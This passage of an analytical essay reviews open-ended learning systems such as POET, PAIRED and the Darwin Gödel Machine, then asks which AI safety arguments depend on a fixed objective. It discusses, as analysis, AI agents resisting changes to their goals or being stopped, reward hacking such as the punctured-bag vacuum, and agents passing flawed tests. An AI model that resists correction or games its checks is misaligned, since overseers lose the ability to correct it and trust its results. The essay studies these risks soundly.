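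3. It tests whether a walker from another terrain would do better than the one already there, and replaces the resident if so.

When the number of terrains exceeds a limit, the system removes the oldest. The reward, the walker's body, the thresholds and the types of obstacle never change.

Wang and colleagues tested whether ordinary optimisation could solve five terrains that POET had invented and solved. They trained new walkers directly on each terrain with the same method. The best scores from five attempts per terrain ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below 230. The walkers learned to move forward and then stop in front of a difficult obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. The score on these terrains was therefore a deceptive objective, like closeness to the exit in Lehman and Stanley's hard maze.

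A stronger control started training on flat ground and gradually increased the obstacles until they matched the target terrain. It could use as much computation as POET had used on that terrain and its ancestors. It worked on many of the easier targets but failed on those that Wang and colleagues classed as "very" or "extremely" challenging.

Moving walkers between terrains was also essential. When Wang and colleagues switched this step off, POET didn't solve any extremely challenging terrains. In one of the full runs, a walker on flat ground learned to move on its knees. Its descendant on a terrain with small stumps learned to stand up to get over them, and POET then transferred this walker back to the flat ground. After 3,000 iterations of training, the kneeling walk reached a score of 309 and the upright one reached 349.

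These controls have the same weakness as the attempt to reproduce Picbreeder's skull, because the researchers chose targets that POET had already solved. Wang and colleagues accept that POET can't guarantee reaching a terrain chosen in advance. But the controls show that rewarding a walker for crossing these terrains wasn't enough to produce one that could cross them.

### Counting new terrains that POET has solved

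The original POET described each terrain by a few numbers, such as the height of its stumps, so it could produce only a few types of obstacle. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced these numbers with a small neural network that computes the height of the ground at each position along the course. This network works much like the ones that generate Picbreeder's pictures, and in theory it can represent any landscape.

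Because its terrains vary so much, Enhanced POET needed a new way to measure novelty. It compares terrains by how the walkers rank on them. Suppose walkers A, B and C finish in that order on flat ground. The system scales their ranks to run from 0.5 to −0.5, so it describes flat ground as (0.5, 0, −0.5). On a terrain with high stumps, C might come first and A last because C lifts its feet the highest. That terrain is described as (−0.5, 0, 0.5), which is about 1.41 away from flat ground. Slightly bumpy ground that leaves the order unchanged is at a distance of zero from flat ground, even if it looks different.

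This measure doesn't require any knowledge of stumps or gaps. When Wang and colleagues tried it with the original types of obstacle, it led to terrains as varied and difficult as those from the hand-designed measure, but took about 82% more computation.

They also proposed measuring progress by the accumulated number of novel environments that the system has created and solved. A terrain counts if it is neither too hard nor too easy for all the walkers produced so far in the run, and if the system eventually solves it. Including old walkers makes it harder to raise the count by returning to old terrains, because one of those walkers may already find them too easy.

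The count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations in the original POET, but in Enhanced POET it was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. These results are medians over five runs, each taking about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

Wang and colleagues repeated the controls on 15 terrains from the early, middle and late parts of the five runs, and added a second standard training method, PPO, and a curriculum that slowly raised the ground from flat to its full height. The controls solved terrains from the early parts but did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late ones. Neither training method solved any of the late terrains when used directly on them.

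The count is not an outer objective. It is a running total that can never fall, so only its rate of growth is informative, and POET doesn't use it to choose terrains. POET chooses terrains by fixed rules that limit difficulty and favour novelty, but don't rank all terrains from worst to best. From these rules we can predict that difficulty would build up again if someone deleted the hardest terrains and their walkers, but not which terrains would appear.

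Wang and colleagues attribute the slower growth to harder terrains needing more training. But they expect the count to level off eventually, because this walker can physically cross only a limited range of terrains. They regard the algorithm itself as arguably unbounded, but it always has to run on some body in some world, and both were fixed here.

### Choosing tasks by regret

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced PAIRED, a system whose task generator has an explicit objective. The generator is trained to produce tasks that maximise the learner's regret, which is the gap between the best possible score on a task and the learner's score. The learner is trained to minimise that regret.

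Write U(π, θ) for the score of policy π on task θ. The learner's worst-case regret is

R(π) = max over θ of [ max over π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ) ]

A minimax-regret policy is one with the smallest possible R. The learner and the generator play a zero-sum game, because the generator gains whatever the learner loses in regret. At an equilibrium of such a game, each side does as well as it can against the worst the other could do. If training reaches an equilibrium, the learner therefore has a minimax-regret policy, and its regret on any task the generator can make is at most the minimum value of R.

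Nobody knows the best possible score on a newly invented task, so PAIRED estimates it with a second learner, the antagonist. As *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) explains, both learners attempt each task several times, and the estimated regret is

antagonist's highest score − learner's average score

If the antagonist's best attempt at a maze earns 0.9 and the learner averages 0.4, the estimate is 0.5. In a maze with no way through, both score 0, so the generator gains nothing by making impossible tasks. But the estimate is also 0 for a solvable maze that neither has learned to solve, so the guarantee depends on how capable the antagonist is.

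PAIRED is a much clearer example of an outer objective than POET. The tasks keep changing, but R is a fixed function of the learner's policy that the designer can write down before the run. R also has a minimum, which gives the process an endpoint.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that this endpoint can come too early. Once the learner has reached the minimum worst-case regret, the generator produces only tasks on which regret can't fall any further, even though the learner may still have a lot to learn on other tasks.

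Suppose one kind of task hides a prize worth 1 behind one of two doors, and the learner gets one guess. It can't do better than choose at random, so it earns 0.5 on average. A policy that happened to pick the right door would earn 1, so the learner has an unavoidable regret of 0.5. The other kind is a maze in which the learner earns 0.7 but could earn 1. Its regret there is only 0.3, so the generator keeps presenting the doors. The learner's regret never exceeds 0.5, so the guarantee holds, but the learner never gets better at the maze.

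Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter objective that selects the minimax-regret policies that also act sensibly on the remaining tasks. In their experiments, learning stalled early with a generator that maximised regret, but continued with an algorithm designed for the stricter objective. The stricter objective is still a fixed one. The early stall also means that an open-ended learner can stop improving because it has achieved its outer objective, even when it could still learn more.

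### When the measure of progress changes too

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, a large space of simulated three-dimensional worlds and multiplayer games. Agents trained there in generations, and each generation learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous one. The researchers put scores from different tasks on a common scale and judged the agents by how their scores were distributed over a set of evaluation tasks. They revised this measure as training went on.

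Revising a measure can make progress hard to see. Suppose we express each score as a fraction of the best score any agent has achieved. An agent with 80 points scores 0.8 when the record is 100, but about 0.6 after another agent raises the record to 133, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. To compare generations, we would have to apply one version of the measure to all of them, and that version would be a fixed objective in hindsight.

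The final agents did well on tasks they hadn't trained on and failed completely on only a small percentage, which were also impossible for humans. But the rules for generating worlds and games were fixed, so XLand tests whether an agent can become competent across a very large space of tasks, not whether that space can grow.

### Coding agents that edit themselves

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change would be beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system changes its own code, measures the result on a set of programming tasks, and keeps an archive of the agents it has produced.

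Each agent consists of a language model and the code around it, which supplies tools and instructions. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It selects a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
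3. The parent edits its own code to make the improvement, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

An agent's chance of being a parent is proportional to

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + n)

where α is the fraction of tasks it solves and n is the number of its children that can edit code. For example, an agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to select the weaker agent.

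The agents can change their tools, their instructions and how they organise their work, but not the language model, the benchmark, the archive or the rule for selecting parents.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from Python software projects, and Polyglot has shorter tasks in several programming languages. They also tested three reduced versions. The first had no archive and always modified the most recent working agent. The second kept the archive but used the original agent to make every change, so the agent doing the editing never improved. In the third, the parent was always the best agent so far.

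| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No self-editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The improvements included a tool for viewing and replacing parts of a file, and a routine that made several attempts at a task and had a language model pick the best. The archive was useful because the best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents on SWE-bench Verified.

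Zhang and colleagues conclude that the archive and self-editing are both essential. The evidence is much stronger for the archive, because almost all the improvement disappeared without it. Without self-editing, the system still gained 19 of the full version's 30 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot. An archive and an unchanging editor were therefore enough for most of the gain. The Polyglot scores come from 50 tasks, so the difference between the full system's 38% and the 28% without self-editing is five tasks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but Zhang and colleagues describe no repeat runs for the reduced versions.

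Choosing the best agent by its score on a few tasks also tends to favour agents that were lucky on those tasks. When Zhang and colleagues tested the best Polyglot agent on the whole benchmark, its score fell from 38.0% to 30.7%, while the starting agent's score hardly changed. This reduced the improvement from 24 points to 16.5, which is still substantial.

They checked whether the improvements carried over to other conditions, with mixed results.

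| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Same benchmark, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Same benchmark, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench Verified clearly learned something general. The agent that evolved on Polyglot did much worse, and gained almost nothing when Zhang and colleagues gave it a different language model. They interpret these results as evidence that the improvements generalise. That claim seems too strong for the Polyglot agent.

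### A fixed benchmark as the outer objective

The Darwin Gödel Machine has an outer objective in much the same sense as MAP-Elites. Ignoring measurement error, the highest benchmark score in the archive can't fall during a run, because the system doesn't discard working agents. We can also state this measure in advance, and we would expect the score to recover if somebody deleted the best agents. The process even has an explicit endpoint, since agents with perfect scores can't be parents and the run would have no parents left if every agent in the archive solved every task.

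The system was still far from that point after 80 iterations, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench Verified. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving, but they say that the underlying language model limits what the agents can achieve. Self-improvement in this version also depends on a single objective. They suggest that future systems could remove that dependence by evolving the tasks as well, "as in true open-ended processes".

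Flawed tests make a fixed benchmark less reliable. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after an audit. According to The Decoder's report, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The audit also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

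Zhang and colleagues had chosen this benchmark partly because they believed all its tasks were solvable. The audit doesn't invalidate the comparison between the full system and its reduced versions, because they all used the same model and the same kind of tests. But it means that the best possible programmer would not necessarily get a perfect score, and that an agent may gain points by writing whatever code the flawed tests accept.

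### Systems that improve how they improve

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores higher on programming tasks will also be better at improving itself. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine (Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a mismatch between these two abilities. It scores an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs, a measure called clade-level metaproductivity. Suppose one agent solves 40% of tasks but its descendants never get past 45%, while another solves 30% and has descendants that reach 55%. If the two had equally many children, the Darwin Gödel Machine would favour the first agent, even though the second ranks higher on the new measure.

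The new measure is closer to what the designers care about, but nobody can know its true value until the descendants exist. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value could simulate the original Gödel machine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine has to estimate that value instead. The benchmark still determines which descendants count as successful.

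*Hyperagents* (2026) makes more of the system editable by combining the agent that performs tasks and the agent that produces new agents in a single program that can modify both. An agent can therefore rewrite the procedure that will generate its successors. *Hyperagents* also extends the Darwin Gödel Machine beyond programming tasks. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) continues this line of research with a method it calls comparative evolution. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while it is working on a problem.

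*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) argues that a program that can rewrite its own improvement procedure can still follow a fixed rule. It treats the agent's code and the archive as part of the changing state, and the language model, code repositories and test feedback as outside resources. If those resources are fixed and the process can use them in a computable way, a single fixed program can simulate the whole process, including changes to the improvement procedure.

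This usefully corrects the idea that a system that edits itself can't be given a fixed description. But a fixed program need not have a fixed objective, as the line of rock-paper-scissors learners illustrates. The argument also depends on the resources staying fixed. Freezing the language model doesn't ensure this if the environment keeps supplying new information, for example when programmers publish new code that the agent can read.

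### A growing line of opponents

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scoring rule and the world fixed but changes the opponents. It uses Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to crash each other. Warriors can overwrite any part of the memory, including their own instructions and an opponent's.

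The name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run just to stay in the same place. Biologists use "Red Queen" to describe species that must keep adapting because their rivals do. The algorithm starts with one warrior. In each round, it evolves a new warrior to do as well as possible against all the earlier ones, which never change. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes and alters the warriors' code, and MAP-Elites stores the best warrior for each combination of two features of its behaviour.

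A battle between N warriors is worth N points, spread evenly over time. At each step, the warriors still running split the points for that step. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through a battle, it gets 0.5 points and the survivor gets 1.5.

For comparison, Kumar and colleagues evolved warriors against a single fixed opponent, repeating this for each of 294 human-written warriors. Of the human-written warriors, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior, but the average evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9% of them. Most of the evolved warriors were specialists that had adapted to one opponent.

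Kumar and colleagues then ran the full algorithm from 96 different starting warriors. They measured each resulting warrior's "generality", the share of 317 human-designed warriors that it beats or ties. Average generality rose over the rounds. One warrior reached about 85%, though Kumar and colleagues chose it as an example of a good one.

These results suggest that changing opponents lead to more general warriors. Generality rose even when each new warrior faced only its immediate predecessor, so a large group of simultaneous opponents wasn't necessary. But a run with many rounds also gets more total search and meets more opponents than a run with one, which could explain the difference. A better control would use the same total search against a fixed, varied set of opponents. If it produced equally general warriors, the variety of opponents would matter rather than the changing objective.

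Keeping old opponents reduced cycles. Kumar and colleagues found 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles among groups of three warriors when warriors trained against up to ten predecessors rather than only the latest one.

### Convergence without a stated target

Kumar and colleagues also compared the 96 runs with each other. They described each warrior's behaviour by its scores against all the human-designed opponents. Over the rounds, warriors from different runs became more alike in behaviour, although their code stayed as varied as before. The researchers compared this to insects and mammals evolving eyes independently.

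Behaviour also changed less from round to round as a run went on. Kumar and colleagues partly expected this slowdown, because each new warrior makes up a smaller share of the opponents when it is added. That share falls from half for the second warrior to a tenth for the tenth, so the current objective changes less each round.

This can't fully explain why separate runs became more alike, since they began with different warriors. Kumar and colleagues think the convergence suggests a "universal attractor" in the space of behaviours. If so, many starting points would lead towards a small set of behaviours, as in Flint's definition of an optimising system. This would be true even though Kumar and colleagues designed the algorithm as an alternative to static optimisation.

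But the evidence for such an attractor is weak. The convergence appears only on average across many runs, and some runs don't show it. Full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds on the curve Kumar and colleagues fitted. They also didn't report disturbing a run to see whether its warriors would return to the same behaviour.

Generality is a candidate for a hidden outer objective. We can define it before the run by choosing the human-designed warriors, and it tends to increase even though the algorithm never measures it. It is also partly a property of the code itself, since a simple statistical model given only a numerical summary of a warrior's code explained about 46% of the variation in generality. But generality can fall in a particular run, so it is not a quantity that the algorithm always increases.

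If the warriors converge on one general-purpose behaviour, an observer will find less and less that is new in how they fight. The system would then fail the novelty condition of Hughes and colleagues, even if their code kept changing. A changing objective can therefore make a learner more robust but less open-ended.

### What the systems have in common

| System | What stays fixed | What changes | What comparisons or tests showed | Did progress level off? |
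|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | The evaluator and the problem | Candidate programs | An open-source system matched or beat its published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks | It must stop at the best possible score, if there is one |
| POET (2019) | Walker, reward, difficulty limits, types of obstacle | Terrains and the networks that control the walkers | Direct training scored at most 39.6 on selected terrains, where success is 230 | Yes, after about 20,000 iterations |
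| Enhanced POET (2020) | Walker, reward, difficulty limits, physics | Terrains, in far more varied shapes, and the networks | Direct training solved none of the late terrains | Slowed slightly, but still rising at 60,000 iterations |
| PAIRED (2020) | The regret objective and the space of tasks | Tasks, learner and antagonist | Later work found that a stricter objective let learning continue | Learning can stall once worst-case regret reaches its minimum |
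| XLand (2021) | The rules for generating worlds and games | Tasks, agents and the measure of progress | Agents did well on most tasks they hadn't trained on | Later generations kept improving on the revised measure |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Language model, benchmark, archive rules | The agents' code | Almost no gain without the archive; a smaller gain without self-editing | Unknown beyond 80 iterations |
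| Digital Red Queen (2026) | The game, scoring rule and past opponents | The newest warrior and the set it must face | Warriors trained against one fixed opponent were specialists | Behaviour changed more slowly in later rounds |

POET offers the best evidence that a fixed part can stop progress. The original version ran out of new terrains because it had only a few types of obstacle. After Wang and colleagues removed that limit, the number of new terrains kept rising, but they expected the walker's body to become the next limit. If the body could evolve too, the simulation's physics or the available computing power might eventually limit progress instead.

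PAIRED shows that continued learning can depend on the rule for choosing tasks as well as the range of tasks available. Its generator could have produced useful mazes, but its objective didn't reward it for doing so.

No such rule has yet been shown to work indefinitely. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) divides open-ended learning into a phase that learns from existing problems and a phase that generates new ones, and describes generating problems that lead to continued progress as an open problem. It also proves that, for a learner that tries to compress its data, the chance of another advance falls exponentially with the time since the last one. If something similar holds for systems like POET, a long period with no newly solved terrains would be a good reason to stop the run, though it couldn't prove that nothing was left to find.

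## Which safety arguments depend on a fixed objective?

Many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous are about optimisers, systems that are very good at pursuing their objectives. Some of these arguments may not apply to open-ended systems if those systems change their objectives as they run. Three of the most common arguments are Goodhart's law, instrumental convergence and the argument from a badly specified reward, and each depends on a fixed objective at a different step.

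### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the claim that a measure stops being a good guide to what we want once someone tries hard to raise it. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) gives the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt. It might learn to puncture its bag so that it can collect the same dirt forever. If the reward is one point per gram and the room contains 100 grams of dirt, a cleaner that works as intended can earn at most 100 points, while one with a punctured bag has no limit. A more thorough search for reward is more likely to find this strategy.

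A milder problem is that the winning score tends to overstate the candidate's true value. Suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus an error, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. If we pick the highest scorer out of 1,000 candidates, its score averages about 4.6 but its true value averages only 2.3. The highest true value among the candidates averages 3.2. Something similar probably happened to the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent on Polyglot, whose score fell when it was tested on the whole benchmark.

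The argument assumes that selection keeps rewarding the same error. Suppose we test the candidates in ten rounds, using a new test with unrelated errors each time, and pick the one with the highest average score. Its true value is about 3.1, close to that of the best candidate. But its true value is still only 2.3 if all ten tests share the same error. Similarly, the vacuum cleaner would gain nothing from the puncture if we rewarded it for covering the floor, but it would still gain if we rewarded it for collecting crumbs. A changing objective therefore weakens Goodhart's law only if the new objectives have different faults from the old ones.

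An outer objective can also differ from what its designer wanted. In the maze without outer walls, robots scored well on novelty by stopping in empty space. An agent that counts both gains and losses of skill as learning progress can keep learning and forgetting the same two things. In both cases, the current objective keeps changing, but the rule that generates it has the same fault throughout.

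### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means, such as money and computing power, which are useful for almost any goal. An agent also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because after the change it would no longer pursue the current one. The best-known versions of this argument are by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012).

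The claim about resisting change assumes that the agent judges the whole future by its current goal. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 per step for 100 steps, and someone plans to change its goal after step 20 to one that also gives 10 per step.

| How the agent judges the future | Value if it blocks the change | Value if it allows the change |
|---|---|---|
| By its present goal, for all 100 steps | 1,000 | 200 |
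| By its present goal, for the first 20 steps only | 200 | 200 |
| By whichever goal it has at each step | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Only the first agent has a reason to resist the change. But the third is indifferent only because the two goals give equal reward. If the new goal gave a reward of 8 per step, the third agent would block the change, and if it gave 12, the agent would try to bring the change about, like the system that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

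If an agent's goals change under an outer rule that it cares about, it has a reason to protect the rule instead. For example, the robot whose job depends on the colour of a light has no reason to interfere with the light if both jobs earn the same reward. But it has a reason to stop someone from rewriting the instructions that connect the colours to the jobs.

The claim about resources is more robust. If an agent expects to have one of ten goals tomorrow but doesn't know which, money that could buy a tool for any of them is much more useful to it than a tool that serves only one. Uncertainty about future goals can make general resources more attractive, as long as the agent cares now about achieving those goals. An agent that looks only 20 steps ahead has much less reason to accumulate resources.

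A POET walker doesn't try to stop the system from changing its terrain, but this isn't evidence against instrumental convergence. Its network only turns sensor readings into movements, so it couldn't plan to protect a goal even if its objective never changed.

### The debate between Stanley and Shapira

In 2024 Kenneth Stanley debated these questions with Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates. Stanley claimed that superintelligence will be open-ended, because prolific creativity is the most distinctive feature of human intelligence. An open-ended process has no destination, and each step depends on what seems interesting. Stanley therefore thinks that people who picture superintelligence as an optimiser will prepare for the wrong risks. He said that "open-endedness is a different kind of danger" and put the chance of catastrophe above zero, but declined to give a number.

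Shapira pressed Stanley on whether survival and reproduction are evolution's objective. Stanley preferred to call them a constraint, because he uses "objective" to mean something not yet achieved, and the first cell already survived and reproduced. He accepted that optimisation happens within evolution, for example when a light-sensitive patch of cells becomes more sensitive, but not that it explains the diversity of life.

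Their disagreement about foresight is more important for safety. Stanley thinks that if people had set out to build a computer in 1844, about a century before the early electronic computer ENIAC, they would have failed because they had no reason to do the research that led to vacuum tubes. Shapira replied that they weren't intelligent enough, and that a superintelligence might have designed a modern computer without the intermediate steps. Stanley answered that a superintelligence would have better hypotheses but would still have to test them, and that nobody can see far ahead in the development of technology.

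The experiments with mazes and Picbreeder pictures partly support Stanley, since they show that some searches fail when they aim directly at a distant target. But those searches used very little knowledge of their problems, so we can't infer from the results how far ahead a much better planner could plan.

Shapira expects capable systems to be powerful optimisers even if they are also creative. A common argument for this view treats goal-directedness as an attractor. Once an agent has a goal, it has a reason to get better at pursuing it and to prevent changes that would make it worse at doing so. Many processes could produce such an agent, but few would remove its goal. The argument is informal and assumes that the agent can control how it changes. If selection or human choices keep replacing the agents in a system, a goal may be lost even when an agent wants to keep it.

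Stanley said he didn't expect instrumental convergence. He distinguishes interests from goals. Shapira asked what would happen if a superintelligence became interested in going to Pluto, and suggested that it might enslave humanity to get there. Stanley replied that it would have many other interests, so it would have to give up too much to devote everything to one of them.

This is a reasonable answer to the worry about a single extreme project, but not to the worry about resources. More energy and equipment would help with every interest, so an agent with many interests could have more use for them than an agent with one. Stanley tentatively suggested keeping humans in the loop, for instance by requiring permission before a superintelligence spends half of the available resources on a huge particle accelerator, but this precaution is needed only if an open-ended system might try to use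 that much.

The argument about resources doesn't depend on who is right about 1844 either, because an agent can recognise that energy will be useful without knowing what it will later discover. Stanley's view of foresight casts much more doubt on predictions that a superintelligence will carry out long, detailed plans than on this argument.

### A badly specified reward

Goodhart's law explains how a system can end up doing the wrong thing. According to the argument from a badly specified reward, the system may also carry on after it understands that its designers wanted something else. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns the planet's resources into them. It could recognise that this goal is trivial and still have no reason to give it up.

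Ecoffet and colleagues explain that the example relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent can be extremely capable and have almost any goal. They accept that such a system seems possible, but point out that most safety research assumes an optimiser "strongly wedded" to a particular objective function, while designers of open-ended systems may intend something different.

To show where the difference lies, Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels:

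- The ideal objective is what the designer wants, including that the system does no harm.
- The explicit incentives are what the algorithm actually rewards.
- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents come to pursue.

In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentives usually translate the ideal objective directly. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the explicit incentives are often based on a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something good.

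Ecoffet and colleagues use biological evolution as a case study, treating its ideal objective as producing beneficial general intelligence. Its explicit incentive, to survive and reproduce, doesn't include intelligence. Humans evolved incentives of their own, such as hunger and sexual desire, which once helped them reproduce. But they can now satisfy sexual desire while using birth control, and in rich countries more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. Humans are therefore clear evidence that a process that rewards one thing can produce agents that don't faithfully pursue it.

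Ecoffet and colleagues go further and argue that nearly everything of moral worth comes from this departure. If people cared only about reproducing, they would have little use for justice or creativity. That may be true, but we are judging the departure as the agents who benefited from it. If an AI system departed from the incentives we gave it, we would be in the position of a designer who wanted people to reproduce and found them using birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that safety may depend on whether the new agents share human values. They add that, if there are objective moral truths, such agents may be more likely to reach the same moral judgements as we do.

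This argument loses its main premise, a fixed objective, if a system's objective keeps changing or its agents develop incentives of their own. But an agent whose own incentives have become stable may pursue them as single-mindedly as the paperclip maximiser pursues paperclips. And if the system faithfully follows an outer objective, as PAIRED does, a mistake in that objective will still affect every task the system generates.

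### Creativity and control

When the designer specifies only the conditions of the search, the results are harder to foresee. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy. Small changes in the starting conditions may have large effects later, but the researchers think open-ended search may also have regularities that designers could learn to exploit.

"Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI: Tensions Between Control and Creativity" illustrates this tension with two imaginary societies that want to develop the same technology. One lets scientists study anything and share everything, so it may also discover and spread new weapons. The other decides what scientists may study and share, so it may never develop the technology at all. Experience with living things doesn't settle which approach is better. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but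 an attempt to increase honey production led to aggressive "killer bees".

Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations and mostly propose experiments. In one, researchers would run a search for a while, copy it several times, and continue each copy with different random choices. If the copies produced similar things, designers would have more reason to trust their predictions. The Digital Red Queen runs provide some evidence of this, because warriors from different starting points became more alike in behaviour on average. But predictable results may still be hard to change, so another proposal tests control by training a program to choose explicit incentives that lead an open-ended search to a stated result. As Ecoffet and colleagues say, this assumes that someone has already written down the ideal objective exactly, so it doesn't solve the problem of specifying one.

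A third proposal is to have novelty search find as many new behaviours as possible without ever testing one in which the robot hits a wall. This is much harder than discarding robots after they crash, because the search has to predict which behaviours will cause a crash before it tries them. It would be a good small-scale version of the problem of making discoveries while avoiding disastrous ones.

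### Prediction without a reward function

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* that because open-ended systems lack an explicit objective, we lose an important way to predict what they will do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, we can expect a trained agent to behave in ways that earn a high reward.

An objective is a limited guide to what a system will do. We can predict from the vacuum cleaner's reward that it will collect a lot of dirt, but not that it will puncture its bag. Some open-ended systems also have a guide, since PAIRED has an explicit objective and POET has fixed rules for choosing terrains.

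Sheth and colleagues also derive unpredictability from the novelty condition of Hughes and colleagues. They infer that if an observer's expected error is higher for one artifact than for another, the observer gives the first a lower probability on average. Strictly, that doesn't follow when the error is the negative logarithm of the probability. Suppose the observer gives the first artifact a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.001 the other half, and always gives the second 0.3. The first then has a higher average error, 3.5 compared with 1.2, but also a higher average probability, 0.45 compared with 0.3.

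Even without this slip, the derivation doesn't show that safety becomes unpredictable. If a program composes ever stranger melodies, a listener may have no idea what comes next but can still be sure it will be a melody. The conclusion is much more worrying for a system that designs viruses, because a small difference between two designs could make one of them dangerous.

The stronger point in Sheth and colleagues is that safety tests go out of date. If a system's goals can change, a test it passes today may not apply next month, even in the same situation. Testing each agent separately isn't enough either, because several agents that don't want to cause harm may end up in a situation where each has to harm others, much as the drivers who each chose the faster road made everyone's total journey longer.

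Sheth and colleagues propose continuous oversight and tests that become harder as the system improves. They also describe a trade-off between safety, speed and novelty. For example, if people can check 30 artifacts a day and a system produces 300, either most go unchecked or the system has to slow down. They suggest that a cheaper monitor could check every artifact and pass only the suspicious ones to people, but it would have to detect kinds of harm that nobody has seen before, which is difficult.

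Another proposal is to let the system explore only within a limited distance of what is known to be safe. If that distance is always measured from the original safe artifacts, the search may fill the permitted space and stop, like novelty search on a line. If it is measured from the latest approved artifact, the limit moves with the search, so 100 steps of 0.1 can take the search a distance of 10 from where it started. Sheth and colleagues say a system can remain open-ended within its constraints, but this is true only if the permitted space still contains enough that is new.

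They also consider the objections that present systems are too weak to justify such limits and that open-ended systems can't be controlled anyway. The first is about when to impose limits. The second would be a reason not to build a dangerous system at all, rather than to build one without safeguards.

### Predicting limits instead of choices

We can predict much of what we need to about a system without knowing its objective. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) considers robots that set their own sub-goals while following an assigned task, such as learning as much as possible. The paper compares these robots to animals, which we can't predict exactly but can live with safely because we know roughly what their bodies, experience and surroundings allow them to do.

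Wang and colleagues gave a small example of such a prediction when they expected the walker's body to limit Enhanced POET. Such predictions are less useful for software that can write its own tools, because those tools change what the software can do.

Van Lier and colleagues argue that nobody can align such robots perfectly with human values, partly because people's values differ and change. They would accept the remaining risk only if designers can limit the possible harm, justify it to the people affected, and revise their assessment as they learn more. They therefore propose introducing the robots in stages, first in public settings and later in private ones, with the option to stop.

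This approach requires people to be able to intervene, but it doesn't require a fixed objective. Van Lier and colleagues exclude robots that choose their own final goals or override the ones they were given. The argument about resisting change matters again for those robots, because preventing people from stopping the experiment would help a robot keep its new goal.
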